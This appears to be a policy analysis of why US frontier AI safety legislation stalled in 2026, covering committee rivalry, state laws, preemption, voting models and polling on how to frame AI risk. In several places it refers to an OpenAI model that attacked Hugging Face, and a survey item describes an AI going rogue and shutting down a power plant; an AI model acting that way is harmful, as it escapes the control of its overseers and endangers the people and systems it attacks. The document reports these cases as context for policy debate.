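Khan, Akengin and colleagues found that specialist committees were important in the state legislatures they studied, which gives some support to the idea of a select committee. But many select committees in Congress can investigate and make recommendations yet cannot send a bill to the floor. Hickenlooper wants his to complement the existing committees, so a bill would probably still need the Commerce Committee's approval. LaCasse reports that House Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist a new one. Bill Foster of Illinois,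 who leads the House effort with Ted Lieu, has said that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, understands that Congress needs to act.

Rivalry between committees probably contributed less to the stall than the dispute over how strict the rules should be. Cruz and Cantwell lead the same committee but disagree about the rules. The rivalry could matter more in 2027, when Democrats will decide which of their committees gets the issue.

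### Why did no bill gather enough support?

On September 15 Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. The other causes partly explain this. Members who favored some kind of rule had sponsored separate bills with few cosponsors, and none had become the basis for negotiations. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing leaders for a vote on their own proposal in mid-September.

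By contrast, Schumer had made the semiconductor law his own project and brought it to the floor. Thune was in a position to do the same for AI in September, and his years of work on the subject gave him reason to. He told reporters that he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", a more cautious promise than the one Schumer made to the antitrust sponsors in 2022.

As with Klobuchar's antitrust bill, the Senate never held a vote that would have shown how many senators supported a frontier AI safety law. The July FRONTIER Act had a promising balance of sponsors, but the House never voted on it either.

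### What did the AI companies ask for?

AI companies did not unite against regulation as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta did in 2022. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that included tests for severe risks, comparable safety reports, third-party audits and a link between compliance and government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) because many of its requirements depend on testing methods that do not yet exist. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

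On September 9 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to pass "foundational" legislation. OpenAI also had reason to look cooperative, because Hawley was investigating its part in the Hugging Face attack. He sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by October 1.

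Anthropic had been asking for rules longer. In 2025 it proposed that the largest developers publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers, and it endorsed California's frontier AI act. These requests overlap with the first steps of the FRONTIER Act, but not with licensing or limits on how fast models improve. A company can more easily support a law that requires its rivals to do what it already does.

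Some evidence suggests that industry opposition was not the main obstacle. If it had been, OpenAI's September campaign should have made a deal easier, but the talks stalled within three weeks. The 2022 privacy bill also failed despite wide industry support. But company support in principle means little until there is a text, and industry groups did object to the text of the June draft.

AI companies and investors funded both sides in the midterms. Leading the Future, a political group that favored a single national standard with light regulation, raised more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safety rules. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory requirements while its president funded a group that opposed strict ones.

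The effect of this spending is hard to judge because many issues decided the elections, and Democrats won large majorities for reasons unrelated to AI money. But the spending did not protect developers from tougher proposals, since the bills that members published in the month after the election were stricter than those of the summer. Hickenlooper, who wants to regulate frontier models as strictly as nuclear weapons and airplanes, won reelection (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Transformer forecasts that candidates will face much more of this money in 2028.

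### What changes in January?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3. They can pass a bill through the House without Republican help, and Cantwell is likely to chair the Commerce Committee again. The bills have moved toward her position. Hashim and colleagues describe three, none of which would displace stronger state laws, and call this change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

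That shift lost the sponsors some Republican support. Obernolte, who wanted a uniform national standard, is not a sponsor of Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, although she says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who released the outline with Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The MONITOR Act has no Republican backer. The sponsors have gained the House majority, which they could have done without, but a Senate bill needs Republican support.

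Investigations may take up much of the new majority's attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that Democrats have promised, including those into AI companies, data centers and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hearings can keep an issue in the news, but the House's investigation of the technology giants led to antitrust bills that never reached the floor.

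A bill will still need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Four Republicans who will be in the next Senate have sponsored or negotiated bills that put duties on frontier developers: Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy. Thune's support would matter most, because a majority party's successful bills usually have the endorsement of a minority leader. But the four want different things. Hawley wants mandatory federal testing, Kennedy wants a kill switch that the government cannot use, Thune wants light regulation, and Cruz wants a bill to address the state laws that the new Democratic bills would leave in place.

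## Would a deal on state laws unlock a federal one?

A senator who votes for a federal ceiling gives up whatever the states already require, so the chance of a deal depends partly on how strict state laws are.

### What do the state laws require?

Three states regulate frontier developers: California under its frontier AI act (SB 53), New York under the RAISE Act and, most recently, Illinois under SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Illinois House passed it unanimously, so Republicans supported it too.

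| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Disclose any use | Disclose any use | Required from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
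| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The laws are similar by design. In March 2026 New York amended the RAISE Act to adopt California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the figures above, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed and the modest ones became law. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Legislators in California and New York also removed mandatory outside testing before their bills became law. A Michigan bill would require outside testing, but it is not close to passing.

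A developer can therefore satisfy all three states with one safety framework, one auditor and prompt incident reports. The complaint about a "patchwork" applies much more to state AI laws in general than to frontier safety laws. Oregon, for example, now lets users of AI companions sue for fixed damages, and Colorado passed a law on AI in hiring, health care and housing. Companies also worry about what states might require next.

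### How have opponents tried to override state laws?

Congress and the White House have made several attempts since 2025.

| Attempt | State rules it would displace | Duration | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all rules aimed at AI | 10 years, later 5 | Senate struck it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | State AI laws | Not settled | Left out of the bill |
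| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | No end date | States kept passing laws |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing AI models | 3 years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in its summary | No vote |
| FRONTIER Act revision and SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | No stricter state rules | Not applicable | No vote |

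The House passed the moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decisions, except for general laws and laws that promoted AI. Congress offered no federal safety rules in return.

The package went through reconciliation, so the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate. To fit that procedure, Senate Republicans made it a condition on federal money. Kohler reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI supported a moratorium. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the critics. Blackburn supported the idea, then turned against it, saying Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law.

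The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, who had led the push for it in the Senate, voted to strike it once the compromise with Blackburn had collapsed. But Republicans held 53 seats and needed only 50 votes, with the vice president breaking a tie, so the filibuster can't explain why they failed.

Quinlan (2025) reported that Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. This time they used the annual defense bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in early December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the language. Blackburn and Hawley opposed it, and Reason (2025) doubted that a separate bill could win 60 votes.

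On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force would have to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. No federal statute regulates frontier AI safety.

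The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of preemption did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that December, or Illinois from following seven months later.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

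### How did the 2026 bills narrow the override?

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, turning their duties into national ones that state attorneys general could still enforce. The draft would also have ended a California rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, along with general laws on product liability, civil rights and privacy.

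The line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) uses chatbot laws as an example. A state could probably keep a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a law that requires changes to a model's training before release might be preempted.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. He told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The reporting deadline supports his objection, because the draft copied California's 15 days and New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour rule.

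In the July bill, the sponsors adopted the 72-hour deadline instead, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. They also limited preemption to the subjects the bill itself regulates. The wording left unclear whether existing state laws on those subjects would survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says states could not impose "new substantive obligations", which suggests that existing laws would remain. But it also says the clause is aimed at statutes like California's, New York's and Illinois's. The Foundation for American Innovation read the clause as covering new state laws.

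Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act outline would set a federal floor instead.

### What are the arguments for a ceiling and for a floor?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued most consistently for a ceiling. Responding to Cantwell's framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) says a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules with a single national set, because a patchwork of state laws has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies.

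A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation gives a more specific reason. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, even though farmers elsewhere had to build new pens. The commentary says farmers can afford new pens, whereas training one frontier model for California and another for everyone else would cost a billion dollars. A state that changed how developers train models would in practice decide which models all Americans could use, though most of them cannot vote in that state.

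This argument doesn't apply to the three existing laws, which mostly require documents, reports and audits. A developer can meet them without changing the model. It would apply to a state law that let officials block a release, and the shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047 came close to that.

Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress should set minimum rules on existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and let states go further. He argues that several legislatures working in parallel will have ideas that a single regulator would miss.

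The history of outside audits supports him. California and New York dropped mandatory audits, but Illinois then adopted them. Within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote, Obernolte and Trahan included audits in a federal draft. If Congress had frozen state law after California acted, no state could have required them.

The best argument for a federal ceiling on state laws is that states can't judge the worst dangers. Testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge that no state agency has. That is a good reason for a federal testing program. A state audit rule wouldn't interfere with such a program, but a state power to block models would, because a state could block a model that the federal government had judged safe. The case for a ceiling is therefore strong for state rules that require changes to a model or block it, and weak for disclosure rules.

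### Why might the state laws stay in place?

The earlier example of pivotal legislators used a scale from 0, where developers have no duties, to 100, which means government licensing. The status quo was at 0, and a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports and independent testing is at 24. Here the president and the senators have the same ideals as before, but state laws have moved the status quo to 30 for the whole country, because the largest developers operate in all three states. The example also adds a senator, the 41st most supportive, whose ideal is 35.

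| Actor (invented numbers) | Ideal | Federal ceilings they prefer to the state laws at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 41st most supportive senator | 35 | Between 30 and 40 |
| 60th most supportive senator | 20 | Between 10 and 30 |
| 67th most supportive senator | 12 | Below 30 |
| President | 5 | Below 30 |

If Republicans propose a federal ceiling at 24, the 41st senator votes no, because that ceiling is 11 points from the senator's position and the state laws are only 5 points away. The 40 senators who want even stricter rules also vote no, and 41 senators are enough to sustain a filibuster.

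Democrats then propose a federal law at 35. The 60th senator is 10 points from the state laws at 30 and would be 15 points from the federal law, so that senator and the 40 less supportive ones block it. The president would veto it anyway. Neither side can move policy away from 30.

When the status quo was 0, the same senators could have passed a bill at 24 over the president's veto. That bill can no longer pass because of the state laws, but those laws have given the country stricter rules than the bill would have.

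The new Senate roughly fits the example. Democrats will hold 56 seats, so the 41st most supportive senator will almost certainly be a Democrat and the 60th a Republican. To pass a ceiling, Republicans would need 16 Democratic votes even if all 44 Republicans agreed, and Hawley opposed the attempt in late 2025.

### Could state laws push companies toward a federal one?

The deadlock depends on senators expecting the state laws to stay as they are. If they instead expected more states to act and the status quo to reach 50, the 60th senator would prefer a federal ceiling at 35, which is 15 points from that senator's ideal rather than 30. The president would prefer it for the same reason. All 60 senators from the 41st to the 100th would vote for it, exactly enough for cloture.

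J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman argued in a 2007 law review article on climate policy that industries that oppose regulation often ask for a federal law once states begin to act, because one national standard costs them less than several state ones.

The history of car exhaust standards fits this argument well. California set its own standards in the 1960s, and carmakers came to accept federal rules because they did not want to build different cars for different states. Congress authorized national standards in 1965, and in 1967 it barred every state except California from setting its own.

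In the 1980s, states also set different efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators. Manufacturers and environmental groups agreed on national standards that displaced most state ones. Ronald Reagan refused to sign a bill containing the national standards in 1986 but signed a new version a few months later, so industry support can help change a reluctant president's mind.

Climate policy, the article's subject, turned out differently. The House passed a climate bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Carmakers got a single national standard for greenhouse gases from federal agencies rather than Congress.

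Privacy is the clearest counterexample. As more states passed their own privacy laws, companies wanted one national law, but more officials also had a state law to defend. Disputes over whether to preempt state laws and whether to allow private lawsuits have helped to stop every federal bill so far.

One likely reason for the difference is how much it costs to comply with several states' rules at once. A carmaker facing two incompatible exhaust standards has to build two engines, while a website can adopt the strictest privacy rules everywhere or vary its settings by state. A frontier AI model would also be expensive to build twice, but current state laws place few requirements on the model itself. If states began to regulate training, companies would have much more reason to accept strict federal rules in return for a ban on stricter state rules.

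OpenAI's conduct fits the theory so far. In 2025 it backed a moratorium that came with no federal safety rules. A year later, when two state laws had been enacted and a third was awaiting signature, it proposed a federal framework with audits. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk. State laws may not be the only reason for the change, because Anthropic's Mythos had also alarmed Washington that spring.

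Supporters of a federal safety law could be pushed toward a deal by fear that courts will strike down the state laws. Suppose the 41st senator sees a 20 percent chance that this happens and returns the status quo to 0. The expected distance from that senator's ideal is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 11 points, the same as under a federal ceiling at 24. If the chance is above 20 percent, the senator prefers the federal law. Trump's task force could therefore help bring about a federal safety law by making its supporters doubt that the state laws will last.

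### Which terms could break the deadlock?

In the example, a federal floor at 24 would leave the effective rules at 30, because the state laws would still apply. No senator would lose anything, and federal duties would remain if a court struck the state laws down. But companies and Republicans who want uniform rules would gain nothing. A floor above 30 would again need the 60th senator's vote.

All three state laws let companies comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. A strict enough federal floor could therefore give companies one set of rules in practice without any preemption. But companies would still depend on three states to accept the federal standard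 and keep accepting it, so they would probably still prefer a ceiling.

The June draft's three-year limit would reduce what opponents lose under a ceiling. In the example, the 41st senator loses 6 points a year under a ceiling at 24, and the limit would stop that loss after three years. The senator would still need something else in return for accepting three years of losses. Trahan's office argued that the limit would keep Congress engaged. Opponents could answer that three years is a long time in AI, and that Congress could extend the ceiling.

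Some safety groups would accept federal preemption of state laws on a narrow subject if the federal rules were strong. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation says a weak federal framework must not displace any state law on frontier AI, and even a strong one should displace little. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

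In the example, the natural compromise is a narrow ceiling at 30, matching the strictest state rules. No state's rules would become weaker, companies would gain uniform rules, and states would lose only the freedom to go further. The July FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican sponsors, came close to this but was stricter in places because it added licensed verifiers and emergency orders.

Even so, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for critical changes, including to the preemption clause. This suggests that safety groups care as much about future state laws as about existing ones. Congress could partly address that concern by exempting states that already have laws, as it did for California's car standards.

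Narrow preemption also gives companies less than they want. They would still face state laws on chatbots, hiring and training data, which differ from each other more than the frontier laws do. The more state laws a federal bill preempts, the more companies will value it and the more senators will oppose it.

In 2025, Blackburn wanted child safety and privacy laws in return for accepting limits on state AI laws. Neither has passed, so Republican leaders couldn't deliver them then and still can't. Democrats might accept limits in return for something states can't provide, such as mandatory federal testing for weapons risks. That trade would be easier to arrange than one across subjects, because the same committees would write both parts.

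Trump's power to veto limits how strict a federal bill can be. Londono, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), argues that any AI bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch, and sees this as an opening for modest rules. But a bill modest enough to weaken the state laws would lose the Democrats it needs for cloture. In the example, the only level of strictness that the president and the 41st senator agree on is the one the states have already set.

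## Which way of framing AI risk wins support in both parties?

Framing a bill means choosing which problem to present it as solving. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could describe the same audit rule as a defense against hackers or as a check on companies that few people trust. Each description would attract different members of Congress and provoke different opponents.

### Who uses which argument?

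| Framing | Members who use it | Bills it suits | Opponents it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security and China | Johnson, Cruz, Scott (R), Slotkin (D) | Limits on chip exports, federal tests for weapons risks | Nvidia, on chips |
| Cyberattacks and infrastructure | Hawley, Houchin (R), Trahan (D) | Incident reporting, outside testing | Businesses wary of more reporting rules |
| Loss of control and extinction | Moran, Kennedy (R), Lieu (D), Sanders (I) | Kill switches, approval before release, a pause | Trump, Johnson, developers facing a pause |
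| Child safety | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | KOSA, chatbot rules | Free speech groups, House members who reject a duty of care |
| Jobs | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Reports on layoffs caused by AI | Employers in every industry |
| Distrust of technology companies | Hawley, Massie (R), Sanders (I), Pallone (D) | Outside audits, liability, leaving state laws alone | The companies, free-market Republicans |

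Arguments about child safety and jobs have broad appeal but fit a frontier AI bill badly. A chatbot can harm a teenager even if the model behind it is too small for any frontier law to cover, and a yearly safety audit would not prevent layoffs. Sponsors who relied on these arguments would face demands to add provisions on chatbots or layoffs, which would bring new opponents.

The dominant argument in Congress has changed twice since 2023. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, compares two Senate hearings. In May 2023, senators on the Judiciary Committee discussed licensing and auditing AI developers. In May 2025, Cruz's Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged senators to regulate AI, but at the second he called proposals for approval before release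 "disastrous". By September 2026, Congress was talking about danger again, and OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory rules.

Even in 2023, the companies had a large part in defining the problem. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and some participants dismissed other ways of governing AI as infeasible or even anti-American. Leach is a critic of the industry, but her witness count doesn't depend on her views.

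### Does the China argument help or hurt?

The argument about competition with China that helped pass the CHIPS Act works against bills that would slow American companies. On September 15, Speaker Mike Johnson said "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge to China, according to Roll Call.

Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which the FRONTIER Act does not contain. The act's sponsors can answer that an audit doesn't stop a company from developing its next model. That answer is less convincing for a bill that requires approval before release, because a Chinese developer can catch up during the review.

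Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to use concern about China to argue for AI regulation. He would support a pause only if it were verifiable and included China, which he considers unlikely. Without one, according to Newsweek, he wants strong regulation at home combined with chip controls, better security at AI labs and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. He argues that these measures would slow China enough for democracies to develop AI more carefully. This approach gives Republicans who worry about China a reason to accept safety rules, but adding chip controls to a safety bill would also draw opposition from Nvidia.

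Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans considered this important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. But that question did not involve a trade-off. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) published a survey that asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of AI companies or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the choice of 43 percent, while 33 percent chose strict rules and the rest were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation, by 48 percent to 42.

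Johnson's argument therefore seems more persuasive to Republican leaders than to their voters. Some conservative men in focus groups last summer did worry that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### What did voters say in 2026?

The most quoted figure, 91 percent support for guardrails, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Asked how important it was for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, 74 percent said very important and 17 percent said somewhat important.

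Another question in the same poll is more useful to sponsors because it includes both a requirement and its downside. When asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, 86 percent of respondents said yes and 9 percent said no.

Other polls show how the parties compare. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll, likely voters said whether they put safety or innovation first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about specific rules in its *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

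| Response | Sample | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 1,007 likely voters, September 15–16 | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| AI is developing too fast | 2,140 adults, September 24–28 | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| AI that makes decisions on matters such as loans or hiring should first pass a government-designed test | National sample, published in July | 78% | 82% | 78% |
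| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 1,007 likely voters, September 15–16 | 19% | 4% | 40% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 points on how fast AI should be developed but by only 7 on how to weigh safety against innovation. A bill would start with a larger partisan divide if its sponsors described it as slowing AI down than if they described it as making AI safe.

Labow also reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults call each of these extremely or very important, while just under half say the same about competing with China. The parties disagree more about competition with other countries and about the environment, so they would agree less on an AI bill that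 also covered data centers' energy and water use.

"Human control" may be a better phrase than "extinction." In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Cyberattacks and biological weapons fall under the first concern, and the FRONTIER Act covers both kinds of danger.

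This support predates the alarm of September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

### Can a different framing change people's minds?

The best evidence would come from an experiment that described the same frontier AI bill in different ways to randomly chosen groups, then compared support among Republicans and Democrats. Research so far has come close to this but hasn't quite done it.

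Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, with extra samples in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, had publicly opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. They showed respondents statements by five public figures without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth," and 35 percent agreed with a statement by David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, about cutting red tape to help American companies win. Investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split respondents, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing.

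Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment did best, at 60 percent. The statements differ in tone and in how much a person has to accept to agree with them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of framing. Few people oppose moral discernment, and agreeing with the Pope's statement doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law.

Toscano and Stone's questions about penalties are more useful for a frontier AI bill. They asked whether companies should face major fines in five situations. Seventy percent said yes if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent said yes if it gave incorrect study help. Support for fines was about as high in the terrorism and power plant cases as in the suicide case, so sponsors of a frontier bill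 may not need to borrow the child safety argument. However, each question described harm that had already happened, and people may be less willing to impose duties to prevent harm that never has.

In a randomized experiment in the same survey, each respondent heard about a Democrat or a Republican who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about limiting state laws, but Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked it.

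Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions about their own votes too literally. The experiment also varied the policy a candidate supported, not the reason given for it, so it is better evidence about preemption than about framing. It suggests that Republican senators from some states risk little by leaving state laws in place.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies. Optimistic messages from companies could therefore weaken support for safety rules, though the study did not test messages about catastrophic risk.

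*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of rules with randomly varied features. Across seven countries, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. If Americans share the preference for government authority, Cantwell's plan for government standards would be easier to explain to voters than a system of private verifiers.

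### What worked on conservatives

The most detailed evidence on how to present catastrophic risk comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. The firm ran focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial as they listen, so researchers can see which lines persuade them.

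In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the risks earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture seemed plausible once participants heard about a real case.

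The script worked best when it began with problems people already knew, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the hacking incident and only then to future catastrophe. It ended with specific rules, including Energy Department testing, incident reports and a kill switch. Conservatives grudgingly accepted these rules, which they preferred to "more regulation" in general. Liberals worried more about whether companies would obey the rules and whether the government could enforce them.

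The groups were small, and the researchers also rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds. Still, the result fits the widespread distrust of AI company leaders in the Quinnipiac poll. It also suggests that Coxon's warning, which came from inside Anthropic, may have persuaded Democrats more easily than Republicans. The researchers tested jobs and child safety as ways to introduce the subject, which doesn't mean that a bill has to regulate either.

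In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, which helps sponsors who would rather not argue about extinction. A Republican senator could therefore vote for testing on cybersecurity grounds without contradicting Trump's claim that fears of extinction are a hoax.

### Why doesn't a popular idea win 60 votes?

After the Newtown school shooting, support for background checks on all gun buyers polled at about 90 percent, almost the same as support for AI guardrails now. In April 2013 a bipartisan proposal to expand the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Fewer people opposed the checks, but many of those who did voted on that issue alone.

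AI has a similar weakness. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll from that May in which 77 percent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. People readily call an issue urgent when a pollster asks about it alone, but a senator who votes against a safety bill is in more danger if voters still care about AI when they weigh it against prices and health care.

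That may have changed in the fall. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the election, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. But those voters would not necessarily vote for the other party to elect such a candidate, and Jain's survey came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. A new survey using Jain's question would measure the pressure on senators better than another poll about guardrails.

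The choices that pollsters offer also affect the answer, so supporters of standards and supporters of a pause can each find a poll that seems to favor them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. The "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on users, a position that few companies defend in public. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

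None of these poll questions covers the issues over which the Senate talks and earlier bills broke down. Support for guardrails doesn't show whether voters want a federal law to displace New York's 72-hour reporting rule, or whether they want the testers to work for the government. Even the 78 percent of Republicans who supported a government-designed test were asked about AI used for decisions on loans, insurance and jobs, so a Republican senator can't infer how they would feel about letting the commerce secretary suspend a model.

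Voters also don't agree on which party to trust on AI. Quinnipiac found that 42 percent of registered voters trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI and 29 percent trusted Republicans. The AP-NORC survey found the parties almost level, at 23 percent to 21, with 39 percent trusting neither. The two surveys used different samples and offered different choices. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if people volunteered it. If many voters trust neither party, a senator can't count on getting credit for a good law.

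### Can attention break a stalemate?

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes quickly. In a stable period, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls an issue, protected by a favorable public image. Critics break that control by redefining the problem. The new definition draws in people who had ignored the issue, and they take it to other committees, courts or states, which attracts still more attention.

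Nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples. In the 1950s most Americans associated it with progress and cheap energy, and a few institutions supervised it, including Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Critics later redefined it as a question of safety and the environment, other committees began holding hearings, and the industry lost its protection. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants to model an AI committee on it, but by Baumgartner and Jones's account the joint committee helped shield the industry from its critics.

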